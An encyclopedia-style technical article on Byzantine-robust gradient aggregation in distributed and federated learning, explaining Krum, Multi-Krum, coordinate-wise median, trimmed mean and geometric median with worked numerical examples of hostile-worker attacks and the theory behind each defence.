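# Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation in distributed and federated learning

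## Distributed training and workers that may send anything

Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many machines when a few of those machines may return wrong or hostile results. Each machine, or worker, computes a proposed update to the model from its own share of the data, and a central server combines the updates into a single step. Ordinary systems average the updates, which lets a single bad worker control the result. Since 2017, researchers have designed other ways to combine updates, with proofs that training still works if at most f of the n workers misbehave. Other researchers have since defeated many of these methods with hostile updates that look ordinary, and there is still disagreement about how useful the proofs are against an attacker who has read them.

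### Gradient descent on many machines

A model has d numerical parameters, written θ. A loss function measures how badly the model does on the training data, and training means changing θ until the loss is small. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves θ a short step in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, so nearly everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random sample called a mini-batch. The estimate is noisy, but its average over all possible mini-batches equals the exact gradient.

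Computing gradients is the expensive part. In 2014 Li, Andersen and colleagues, in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*, described the layout that work on Byzantine workers mostly takes for granted. The training data lie spread over the workers. In each round every worker computes a gradient on its own part and pushes it to the server; the server aggregates what it receives and changes the parameters; the workers pull the new parameters and start again. (In their system the "server" is itself a group of machines, each holding part of θ, but for the mathematics it can be one.) One round then reads

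$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma \, F(g_1, \ldots, g_n)$$

where $g_i$ is the vector from worker i, the learning rate γ sets the length of the step, and F is the aggregation rule, the function that turns n received vectors into one update. In ordinary training F is the average.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 3, and a learning rate of 0.1. Five workers send the gradients 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.05. Their average is 1.05, so the parameter moves to 3 − 0.1 × 1.05 = 2.895. All five workers computed their gradients correctly, and the values differ because each worker drew a different sample.

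Federated learning keeps this arrangement but leaves the data with their owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, whose photographs and typed text are useful for training and too private to upload. Uploading is also slow: they assumed 1 MB/s or less, against computation on the phone that is close to free. Their algorithm, federated averaging, therefore has each worker do more between messages. The server picks a random fraction of the phones and sends them the current model. Each phone runs several SGD steps on its own data and returns the resulting model $\theta^{(i)}$, and the server takes the average

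$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m} \, \theta^{(i)}$$

in which $m_i$ is the number of examples on phone i and m the total over the phones taking part. The difference between the model a phone received and the model it returns plays the part of the gradient. If each phone takes only one step, on all its data, the method is gradient descent again. With more local steps it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronized SGD. McMahan and colleagues listed phones that "send corrupted updates" among the problems a deployed system must face, and left them aside.

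The same mathematics covers quite different systems, and a bad worker has different opportunities in each. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, separate training in a data centre from federated training among organisations ("cross-silo") and among consumer devices ("cross-device"):

| | Data centre | Organisations | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
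| Number of workers | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Who can read a worker's data | any worker | that worker only | that worker only |
| How often one worker takes part | potentially every round | potentially every round | probably once |

A typical federated learning system that trains on phones selects 50 to 5,000 of them for each round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds. An attacker who controls one phone may be selected for only one round and have little effect. But when ten hospitals train a model together, a dishonest one can attack in every round and change its attack as training goes on.

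### Byzantine faults

Machines in large clusters often fail. In three months of job logs from a large internet company, Li and colleagues found that 7.8% of machine-learning jobs of about 100 machine-hours failed, as did 24.7% of those of about 10,000. Most of these jobs failed because they lost machines or had to give way to other jobs. Such failures are easy to recognise because a machine that stops sends nothing.

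A Byzantine fault is the opposite extreme, because its definition puts no limit on the faulty behaviour. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the name by describing generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the algorithm, but the traitors "may do anything they wish". A proof that covers Byzantine faults therefore covers every other kind too, including a machine that works perfectly under the control of an enemy. Results typically guarantee that the system behaves correctly as long as at most f of its n members are faulty, whichever ones they are and whatever they do. They guarantee nothing when f + 1 members are faulty. Choosing f in practice is a separate difficulty.

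Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied the idea of Byzantine failures to SGD. They define a Byzantine worker as one that may send the server any vector. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes, as well as deliberate attacks.

### Why the usual cure does not carry over

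A standard remedy for Byzantine faults in distributed computing is replication, in which several processors do the same computation and the system takes the majority answer. Lamport and colleagues stated that this requires all the healthy processors to produce the same output. They will if they start from the same input, and any answer that differs from theirs is then wrong.

SGD breaks that condition by design. The honest workers above sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.05, and a vote is meaningless when every value is different. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways of applying replication anyway. The workers could agree on a data sample and all compute its gradient. Their answers would then match, but n machines would be doing the work of one, which defeats the purpose of distributing it. Or the workers could each use their own sample and agree on whose update to adopt, but then nobody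 could check that the adopted update came from real data.

A compromise is to repeat each gradient just often enough to outvote the bad workers. That takes 2f + 1 copies, so fifteen workers with f = 2 would deliver three distinct gradients per round instead of fifteen. These defences have rigorous guarantees, as Avent and colleagues note, but they generally need a server that can read the data or shuffle them among workers. A data centre can do this if it has the resources, but federated learning rules it out because only the owner may see a worker's data, so no one else can recompute its gradient.

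The server has n vectors, all different and most of them from honest workers, and must approximate the average of the honest workers' vectors. This is the statistical problem of estimating a mean from a contaminated sample, and most of the later theory treats it that way.

### The threat model

The assumptions about the attacker have hardly changed since 2017. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) assumes that up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, with f < n/2, and that the server does not know which. The Byzantine workers may collude, and they have access to everything that passes between the honest workers and the server. Blanchard and colleagues add that the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule. An attacker who sees the honest updates before choosing its own is usually called omniscient. The attacker gains no particular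 advantage by sending nothing, because the server waits a fixed time and then counts a missing vector as zero. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (November 2026) still makes nearly the same assumptions. Its only restriction on the attacker is that Byzantine workers cannot predict the server's random choices, although they can react once the server has announced them.

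The condition f < n/2 is necessary. Suppose two of four workers send 1 and the other two send −1,000. Either pair could be the honest one, and the server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. In Lamport's Byzantine generals problem, more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal if they use oral messages, because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Workers that all report to a single server cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients, so an honest majority can be enough.

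That saving depends on trusting the server. Blanchard and colleagues assumed a reliable one and remarked that replication works for the server, though not for the workers. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues write in *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning* that the earlier defences against Byzantine workers all relied on such a server. Without it, the old bound returns for the servers. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) requires at least 2f + 1 workers to withstand f bad ones, but at least 3f + 1 servers to withstand f bad servers.

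An omniscient attacker knows the model's parameters and sees every honest update before sending its own. In federated learning every participant receives the current model, so the first assumption is realistic, but few real attackers could see every honest update in advance. The case for assuming omniscience anyway is that a defence that holds against the strongest attacker also holds against weaker ones, including data poisoning, where the bad workers follow the protocol but train on corrupted data. The drawback is that the theory may demand more than a given system needs. Avent and colleagues raised that possibility for data poisoning in 2019, and Boudou and colleagues have since shown that data poisoning and Byzantine attacks differ in their effect on stability. Stability measures how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes, and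 a less stable method can do worse on new data. For convex losses and one aggregation rule with optimal guarantees on the training data, poisoning worsens stability by a term of order f/(n − f), which stays below 1. Byzantine workers, once they make up a third of the total, can worsen it by order √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit as f approaches n/2. The proof relies on the attacker seeing all the traffic, because the bad workers watch for the one changed example and switch their behaviour when it appears.

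### One bad worker controls any weighted average

Blanchard and colleagues opened their analysis with a short lemma about the rules then in use. Let the server combine the vectors with fixed non-zero weights,

$$F(g_1, \ldots, g_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \, g_i ,$$

and let u be any vector whatever. A single Byzantine worker can make the output equal u. If it is worker n, it sends

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i \, g_i\Big).$$

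Multiplied by $\lambda_n$, this cancels the contribution of everyone else and leaves u. That is the whole proof.

In the earlier example with five workers, suppose the fifth is hostile. The other four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 4.2. To move the model the wrong way at roughly its normal speed, the fifth worker must make the average −1, so it sends 5 × (−1) − 4.2 = −9.2. The parameter then goes from 3 to 3.1 instead of falling to about 2.9. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same attack for distributed SGD in general.

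Giving a suspect worker a small weight does not help. Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, as they might be in federated averaging if the fifth worker had little data. The four honest workers contribute 0.97, and the fifth can still make the average −1 by sending −39.4. Only a weight of zero would stop it, and to assign that, the server must already know which worker is bad. The attacker needs to know what the other workers send only if it wants a particular result. With equal weights, a buggy machine that returns 1,000,000 instead of 1 raises the average to about 200,000, which will also wreck the model.

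### Why a median holds, and how far

In the list 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, −9.2, the last number is an obvious outlier. A server that discards it is no longer using fixed weights, so the lemma doesn't apply, but the server now needs a way to decide how far from the rest is too far. The usual reference is the variance, the average squared distance of the honest values from their mean. The four honest values have mean 1.05 and variance 0.0125. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.11, so −9.2 lies about 92 standard deviations from the mean.

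The median, the middle value after sorting, discards such a number without a threshold. The sorted list is −9.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, and its median is 1.0. If the fifth worker sends a million instead, the median is 1.1. Whatever it sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, within 0.05 of the honest mean. In general, the median lies between two honest values when n > 2f. If it were larger than every honest value, more than half the list would lie below the median, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a median smaller than every honest value. Lamport and colleagues used this property in 1982 for honest processors that disagree because they read a clock while it was advancing. They replaced majorities with medians, which keeps the agreed value within the range of the readings.

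Robust statistics measures this contrast with the breakdown point, the largest fraction of bad inputs a rule can tolerate before its output can be made arbitrarily wrong. The average has a breakdown point of zero. The median's is two fifths for five values and approaches one half as the number of values grows. No useful rule can have a breakdown point above one half, by the argument about the four workers.

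An aggregation rule with a high breakdown point can still give a wrong output, because an output can stay within bounds and be wrong. Suppose the four honest workers had sent −5, −1, 3 and 7. Their mean is 1, much as before, but their variance is 20. The fifth worker can now put the median anywhere from −1 to 3, so it can again reverse the step by sending −1, a value that an honest worker also sent. The median has not broken down, and there is no outlier to detect. The attacker's influence depends on how much the honest workers disagree. Larger mini-batches reduce that disagreement (averaging over b independent examples divides the variance by b) but require more computation per round. They do not remove heterogeneity, the differences that come from workers holding different kinds of data.

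Real gradients also have millions of coordinates or more, and vectors, unlike numbers, have no natural order and so no obvious middle. Variance also adds up across coordinates. If each of d coordinates has variance σ², the whole vector has variance dσ². With a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate and a million coordinates, a gradient from an honest worker is typically about 100 away from the true one. Blanchard and colleagues called the step from the median to many dimensions "not trivial", and Krum, the first aggregation rule with a proof of resilience, was their attempt at it.

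## 2017: Krum and the first guarantee

Vectors have no order, but the distances between them are easy to compute, so a natural replacement for the median is the received vector closest to all the others. The server sums each vector's squared distances to the rest and outputs the vector with the smallest sum. A single Byzantine worker can do little against this rule, because if it sends a vector far from the honest ones, its sum becomes the largest and the server ignores it.

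Two Byzantine workers can defeat it. Write ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v, and $\bar g$ for the average of all n received vectors, which is also called their barycentre. For any vector u,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|u - g_i\|^2 = n\,\|u - \bar g\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|g_i - \bar g\|^2 .$$

The last sum is the same for every u, so the server chooses the vector nearest the average, and a single Byzantine worker can move the average anywhere. Blanchard and colleagues described an attack that exploits this. All but one of the Byzantine workers send distant vectors that move the average to a point they choose, and the remaining one sends that point as its vector. Its distance from the average is zero, so the server selects it.

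In the earlier example, five honest workers sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.05. Now two hostile workers join them and try to make the server output −1. One sends −11.25 and the other sends −1. The seven values add up to −7, so their average is exactly −1. The sum of squared distances to the other values is about 126 for −1 and about 151 for 0.9, the honest value with the lowest sum, so the server outputs −1 and the model moves the wrong way.

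The remote vector does damage because it counts in every other vector's sum of distances. One solution is to examine every subset of n − f vectors and keep the most tightly packed subset. This resists remote vectors, but 25 workers with f = 5 give 53,130 subsets, and 100 workers with f = 20 give about 5 × 10²⁰. Krum gets a similar effect with far less computation by leaving out of each vector's sum the vectors farthest from it.

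### Krum step by step

Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire around the end of the eighth century. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of received vectors.
2. For each worker i, it finds the n − f − 2 vectors closest to $g_i$, not counting $g_i$ itself. These are the neighbours of i.
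3. It adds up the squared distances from $g_i$ to its neighbours, which gives the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{neighbours of } i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2 .$$

4. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. If several workers tie, it takes the one with the smallest number.

Each vector's score leaves out f + 1 of the n − 1 other vectors, which is one more than the number of Byzantine workers, and the proof depends on leaving out that extra vector.

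In the example n = 7 and f = 2, so each score uses three neighbours:

| Worker | Sends | Three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 | 0.0725 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.05, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.05, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.1, 1.05, 1.0 | 0.0725 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.0275 |
| 6 (hostile) | −1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 | 11.8 |
| 7 (hostile) | −11.25 | −1, 0.9, 1.0 | 402.7 |

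Workers 2 and 3 tie, and the server outputs 1.0. The value −11.25 now affects only its own score, so it can no longer lead the server to select −1.

With real gradients, only the distance calculation changes. Each of roughly n² distances takes about d operations, and sorting n distances for each of n workers adds n² log n, for a total of order n²(d + log n). *Brief Announcement*, a short notice from July 2017 by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, gives the total as order n²d, which the server can achieve by selecting the nearest vectors without fully sorting the distances. For 25 workers and a million parameters, there are 300 pairs, so computing the distances takes about twelve times as much work as a plain average. Earlier methods for agreeing on a vector despite Byzantine participants took on the order of nᵈ operations, which is impractical beyond a handful of dimensions.

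### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

Blanchard and colleagues had to define success before they could prove anything about such a rule. They assume that the honest vectors are independent random draws from one distribution G whose mean is the true gradient g. This assumption fits workers that sample from a shared data set, but not phones whose owners have different habits. The f Byzantine vectors can take any value and may depend on the honest ones.

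An aggregation rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, if it satisfies two conditions whatever the Byzantine workers send. The first is

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, \, g \rangle \;\ge\; (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0 .$$

Here 𝔼F is the output averaged over the workers' random samples, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. With a small step size γ, an update changes the loss by about −γ⟨F, g⟩, so the condition means that the update reduces the loss on average. When α is 0°, the expected reduction is at least as large as with the true gradient, and when α is 30°, it is at least half as large. A rule can satisfy the condition and still increase the loss in some rounds.

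The second condition limits how large the output can be. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the quantity 𝔼‖F‖ʳ must be at most a fixed linear combination of products

$$\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_1} \cdots \mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_{n-1}}, \qquad r_1 + \cdots + r_{n-1} = r .$$

The second condition requires that if honest gradients are rarely enormous, the output is rarely enormous. Without it, a rule could output g in nearly every round and occasionally a gigantic vector in a random direction. The rule would satisfy the first condition because the gigantic vectors would cancel in the average, but just one of them would ruin the model.

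### The theorem

Let σ² be the honest variance per coordinate, so that 𝔼‖G − g‖² = dσ². Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if

$$2f + 2 < n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\| ,$$

where

$$\eta(n,f)^2 \;=\; 2(n-f) \;+\; \frac{2f}{n-2f-2}\,\Big[\, f\,(n-f-1) + (n-f-2) \,\Big] .$$

The angle α satisfies sin α = η√d·σ/‖g‖. The first premise allows up to 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, and the allowed fraction approaches one half as n grows. The second premise requires the true gradient to be large relative to the noise in honest workers' gradients.

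The proof compares the chosen vector with the average of the honest vectors among its neighbours, which it uses in place of g. If the chosen vector is honest, the comparison is easy because two independent honest vectors have an expected squared distance of 2dσ². The comparison is harder if the chosen vector $g_k$ comes from a Byzantine worker, because nothing is known about how the attacker constructed it.

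What is known is that $g_k$ won, so its score is no higher than that of any honest worker i. The honest score may itself include distances to Byzantine vectors, but worker i has f + 1 non-neighbours and there are only f Byzantine workers. At least one non-neighbour is therefore honest. Call it ζ. Every neighbour of i, hostile or not, lies at least as close to i as ζ does. If b of the neighbours of i are Byzantine, and h of the neighbours of $g_k$ are honest, then

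$$\Big\| g_k - \text{average of its honest neighbours} \Big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{h}\Big( \sum_{j} \|g_i - g_j\|^2 + b\,\|g_i - g_\zeta\|^2 \Big),$$

where the sum runs over the honest neighbours j of i. Only distances between honest workers remain on the right. The attacker may choose $g_k$ freely, but if it is to win it must lie about as close to some honest vectors as honest vectors lie to one another. This is the counterpart of the median's position between two honest values. The first premise enters through h, which is at least n − 2f − 2 and must not be zero.

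The remaining steps turn this into a bound on the average output, ‖𝔼F − g‖² ≤ η²dσ². If η²dσ² < ‖g‖², then 𝔼F lies in a ball around g that does not reach the origin, and its angle to g is at most α. The constant η is large because the proof sums the bound over every worker that might be chosen and every honest worker that might be ζ. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a better proof could reduce η and whether 2f + 2 < n is the true limit.

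In the seven-worker example, the honest values have mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.1, and η is about 7.35. If we take these as the true gradient and σ, the second premise holds because ησ is about 0.735, which is less than 1.05. It would fail if the mean fell to 0.7 with the same spread.

### How long the gradient must be

For n = 25 and f = 5, η is √126.9, or about 11.3. A model with a million parameters has √d = 1,000, so the gradient's norm must exceed about 11,300 times the per-coordinate σ. If the gradient is spread evenly over the coordinates, each coordinate's true slope must be more than 11 times the standard deviation of an honest worker's estimate. At twice the required norm, the guaranteed angle is 30°.

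The requirement becomes stricter as the server allows for more Byzantine workers:

| n | f | η(n, f) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 11.3 |
| 25 | 8 | 19.0 |
| 25 | 11 | 58.6 |
| 250 | 50 | 85.2 |

The last row has ten times as many machines as the second and the same share of Byzantine workers. Adding machines makes the premise harder to meet, even though more machines should give the server more information. In general, η grows like n when f is a fixed share of n, and like √n when f is fixed.

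A mini-batch of b examples reduces σ only by a factor of √b, so reducing σ by a factor of k takes k² examples. Suppose the model has a million parameters and the gradient norm is 1,000 times the σ of a single example, which makes the gradient about as long as the noise in one example's gradient. With n = 25 and f = 5, every worker then needs a batch of at least 127. If the gradient shrinks to a tenth of that length and the noise stays the same, the batch must grow to about 12,700, and at a hundredth it must exceed 1.2 million.

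Even when larger batches are possible, they mean fewer updates for a fixed budget of gradient computations. *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* analyses this trade-off and finds that the batch size with the best theoretical bound increases with the fraction of Byzantine workers.

Training is supposed to shrink the gradient g to zero, but the gradients of individual examples usually still disagree at a minimum. For any fixed batch size, the second premise then fails at some point before the minimum. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the gradient converges to zero with Krum, under standard conditions on the learning rate and the noise and a condition on the shape of the loss far from the origin. But their theorem assumes the second premise at every value of the parameters, so the noise would have to be zero wherever the gradient is. That can happen if the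 model fits every training example perfectly, which is not the usual case.

They acknowledged this and offered a weaker interpretation, that the parameters reach a basin where ‖g‖ ≤ η√d·σ and the loss is "almost flat". That phrase seems generous, since with the numbers above, a slope of up to 11 standard deviations in every coordinate still counts as flat. They also noted that Byzantine workers may use the noise inside the basin to bias the server's choice.

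None of this proves that Krum fails inside the basin, since the premise is a sufficient condition for resilience and a looser one might be enough. Still, the ratio of noise in the honest workers' gradients to gradient length remained central to later work. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) treats it as a key quantity for any rule that approximates a high-dimensional median, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates Krum's premise as a condition on that ratio, with the same constant η.

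The convergence proof relies only on Krum's (α, f)-resilience, so the result, including the basin, also holds for any other rule with that property.

### The 2017 experiments

Blanchard and colleagues also tested Krum on two small tasks, spam filtering on the Spambase data set and handwritten digit recognition on MNIST. For spam, they used a neural network with two hidden layers and 20 workers, and each honest worker computed its gradient on just three examples. This description follows their patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020).

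In the first attack, the Byzantine workers sent random Gaussian vectors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 200 in each coordinate. When they made up 33% of the workers, training with averaging did not converge, while training with Krum progressed as it did without an attack. When every worker was honest, training was faster with averaging than with Krum.

In the second attack, which the paper called omniscient, each Byzantine worker computed an accurate gradient on the whole training set, reversed it and scaled it to a large length. The experiments measured error after 500 rounds at various batch sizes. Once the batch size reached 20, Krum with 45% Byzantine workers was as accurate as averaging with none. The pattern was similar on MNIST with a small convolutional network.

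If those runs also used 20 workers, 45% means nine Byzantine workers. The theorem requires 2f + 2 to be less than the number of workers, but here both are 20. To see why Krum still worked, suppose the nine Byzantine workers send identical vectors. Each vector's score uses the distances to its 20 − 9 − 2 = 9 nearest neighbours. A Byzantine vector has only eight identical copies, so its score must also include the distance to a faraway honest vector. Each of the eleven honest vectors has ten other honest vectors to draw its nine neighbours from.

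Both attacks sent very large vectors, which limits what the results can show. In a model with 10,000 parameters, a Gaussian vector of the kind used has a length of about 20,000, and two such vectors lie about 28,000 apart, too far for the attackers to support one another. Blanchard and colleagues called the Gaussian behaviour "rather mild". The omniscient workers knew the true gradient but lost that advantage by sending exaggerated vectors. Krum is designed to exclude distant vectors, and its proof leaves attackers free only near the honest vectors, where neither attack placed its own. Later attacks did, for instance with the small reversed gradients of *Fall of Empires* (2019).

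The referees' reports that NIPS (2017) published with the paper contain other objections. One referee pointed out that the data sets were small enough for a single machine, that the batch size of three was unexplained, and that round 500 was early in training. Even with batches of 100, 500 rounds would use 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST's 60,000. (That count suits Krum, which uses one worker's batch per round, but averaging would have used every worker's.)

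Another referee voted against the paper and did not change that vote. Krum performed much worse than averaging without an attack, and the referee thought that a Byzantine share of one third was unrealistically high and that averaging would remain the better choice at realistic failure rates. The complaint about Krum's performance without an attack is fair. The argument about failure rates holds for occasional, mild faults, but a single hostile worker can control an average.

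### Multi-Krum

Krum converges slowly without an attack because it discards all but one of the gradients. Averaging 20 honest gradients divides their variance by 20, whereas Krum's output is roughly as noisy as a single worker's gradient. Multi-Krum reduces this noise by averaging the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores. It is the same as Krum when m = 1 and the ordinary average when m = n.

In the seven-worker example, m = 5 selects exactly the honest workers and gives their mean, 1.05. With m = 6 the server also includes −1 and the output drops to 0.71, and with m = 7 the output is −1 again. If all f Byzantine workers are present, any m above n − f puts at least one of their vectors in the average. Even when m is n − f or less, a Byzantine vector can still be selected if it is close enough to the honest ones to score well.

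On the spam task, Multi-Krum with m = n − f learned as efficiently under the 33% Gaussian attack as averaging did without an attack, and it did best of all the rules tested under that attack. When all workers were honest, it was about as fast as averaging. The attack distinguished poorly between rules, however, since two others proved about as robust as Krum. One was the medoid, the received vector with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the others, which had no resilience theorem. The other averaged all the vectors with probability 1/t in round t and used Krum otherwise. Over 500 rounds it would average about seven times, always including the first round, and each time one hostile worker could have set the model to any value.

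In their first paper, Blanchard and colleagues analysed a slower procedure than the version that worked best. In this procedure, the server runs Krum, removes the selected vector and repeats until it has selected m vectors. They sketched a proof for large n that requires 2f + 2 < n − m. With n = 25 and f = 5, this allows m up to 12, while the setting in the experiments would be m = 20. They left the resilience of the faster version, which scores the vectors only once, as an open problem. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) have since bounded its worst-case error in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

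Setting m = n − f also assumes the server knows f, as one of the NIPS referees objected. Krum needs f too, to decide how many neighbours to count. If the server sets f = 1 in the seven-worker example when two workers are hostile, each score counts four neighbours. Krum still returns an honest value, but Multi-Krum with m = 6 includes −1 in its average.

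## 2018: Median, trimmed mean and Bulyan

Krum scores each gradient as a whole. The server can instead treat the n gradients as d lists of n numbers, one list per coordinate, and take the median of each list. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) used this idea to work out how accurate a trained model can be when some workers are Byzantine. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) proved that this coordinate-wise median gives (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, the property that Blanchard and colleagues had defined for Krum.

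### One coordinate at a time

Suppose seven workers train a model with two parameters, and worker 7 is hostile:

| Worker | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −2.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −1.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| 6 | 1.3 | −2.1 |
| 7 (hostile) | −6 | 3 |

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each column. The first column in order is −6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, so its median is 1.0, and the median of the second is −1.9. The resulting vector, (1.0, −1.9), takes its first number from worker 5 and its second from worker 4, and no worker sent that vector.

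The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2b. The server must set b to at least f. With b = 1, the trimmed mean drops −6 and 1.4 from the first column, and the other five values average 1.04. In the second column it drops −2.3 and 3, and the other five average −1.82.

Some papers use the name "trimmed mean" for a different rule, which averages the n − f values nearest to the median. Xie and colleagues called this rule "mean around median". Here it drops only −6 and 3, so it returns the honest average exactly:

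| Rule | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six honest workers | 1.10 | −1.90 |
| Average of all seven | 0.09 | −1.20 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | −1.90 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 1.04 | −1.82 |
| Mean around median | 1.10 | −1.90 |

Mean around median does so well because worker 7 sent extreme values. If worker 7 sends 0.7 in the first coordinate instead of −6, the median is still 1.0, but the value farthest from it is now 1.4, which came from an honest worker. Mean around median drops 1.4, keeps 0.7 and falls to 0.98. The trimmed mean stays at 1.04, as it would if worker 7 sent any other value below 0.8.

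The trimmed mean has a different weakness. In an experiment in *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), six of 20 workers sent the negative sum of the honest gradients multiplied by 10²⁰, and training with the trimmed mean converged to bad solutions. The paper's own rule, also called Phocas, averages the values nearest to the trimmed mean, and it performed as if there were no attack. The trimmed mean probably failed because the six hostile values all lie on the same side in any one coordinate. Trimming six values from each end removes them, but also removes the six honest values that point most strongly in the right direction. With normally distributed noise, the average of the eight remaining honest values is off by about 0.65 standard deviations, which reverses the step in any coordinate whose true slope is smaller than that error.

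Coordinate-wise rules also tolerate some faults that Krum cannot. Xie and colleagues allowed a different set of f workers to be wrong in each coordinate, as might happen if a faulty network link flips bits. Every vector may then contain an error, so rules such as Krum that output one of the received vectors fail. In the *Phocas* experiments, one of the 20 values was corrupt in each of the first 1,000 coordinates, and only the trimmed mean and Phocas withstood this.

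### The geometric median

The geometric median keeps the vectors whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the received vectors:

$$\operatorname{GeoMed}(g_1, \ldots, g_n) = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y - g_i\| .$$

Restricting y to the received vectors gives the medoid from the 2017 experiments. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the average. Without the squares, a distant vector has no more influence than a near one, because the gradient of ‖y − g_i‖ with respect to y has length 1 at any distance. The geometric median has no closed formula, but the server can approximate it in time nearly proportional to nd.

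In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), the server divides the gradients into groups, averages each group and takes the geometric median of the averages. Averaging reduces the noise, but one Byzantine worker can corrupt its whole group's average, so most groups must contain no Byzantine workers.

For all these rules, the resilience theorems have the same kind of premise as Krum's, η√d·σ < ‖g‖, where σ is the honest standard deviation per coordinate. Only the constant η differs. The formulas of Xie and colleagues give these values:

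| n | f | Krum | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Mean around median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 11 | 58.6 | 34.9 | 3.7 | 11.8 |
| 250 | 50 | 85.2 | 37.7 | 14.1 | 44.7 |

The median's constant is √(n − f). In each coordinate, the median lies between two honest values, so its squared error is at most that of the worst honest worker. That is at most the sum of the squared errors of all n − f honest workers, which is (n − f)σ² on average. This bound is crude, and it shrinks as the number of hostile workers grows, even though more hostile workers cannot make the median more accurate. The constants in the table therefore reflect the proofs at least as much as the rules.

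The median also needs less computation than Krum, about nd operations instead of n²d. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, 6 of 20 workers sent large random vectors. The geometric median and mean around median did as well as averaging did without an attack. The coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum and the medoid were the slowest.

### How accurate the trained model can be

Krum's theorem concerns the direction of each step, and it assumes that workers can draw fresh samples for ever. Yin and colleagues fixed the amount of data instead. Each worker holds s examples, all drawn once from the same distribution, and the honest workers compute their gradients on these examples in every round. The error is the distance between the final parameters and those that minimise the average loss over the whole distribution. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at no less than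 some fixed rate everywhere, the error after enough rounds is of order

$$\frac{f}{n\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}} \quad \text{(trimmed mean)}, \qquad \frac{f}{n\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}} + \frac{1}{s} \quad \text{(median)}.$$

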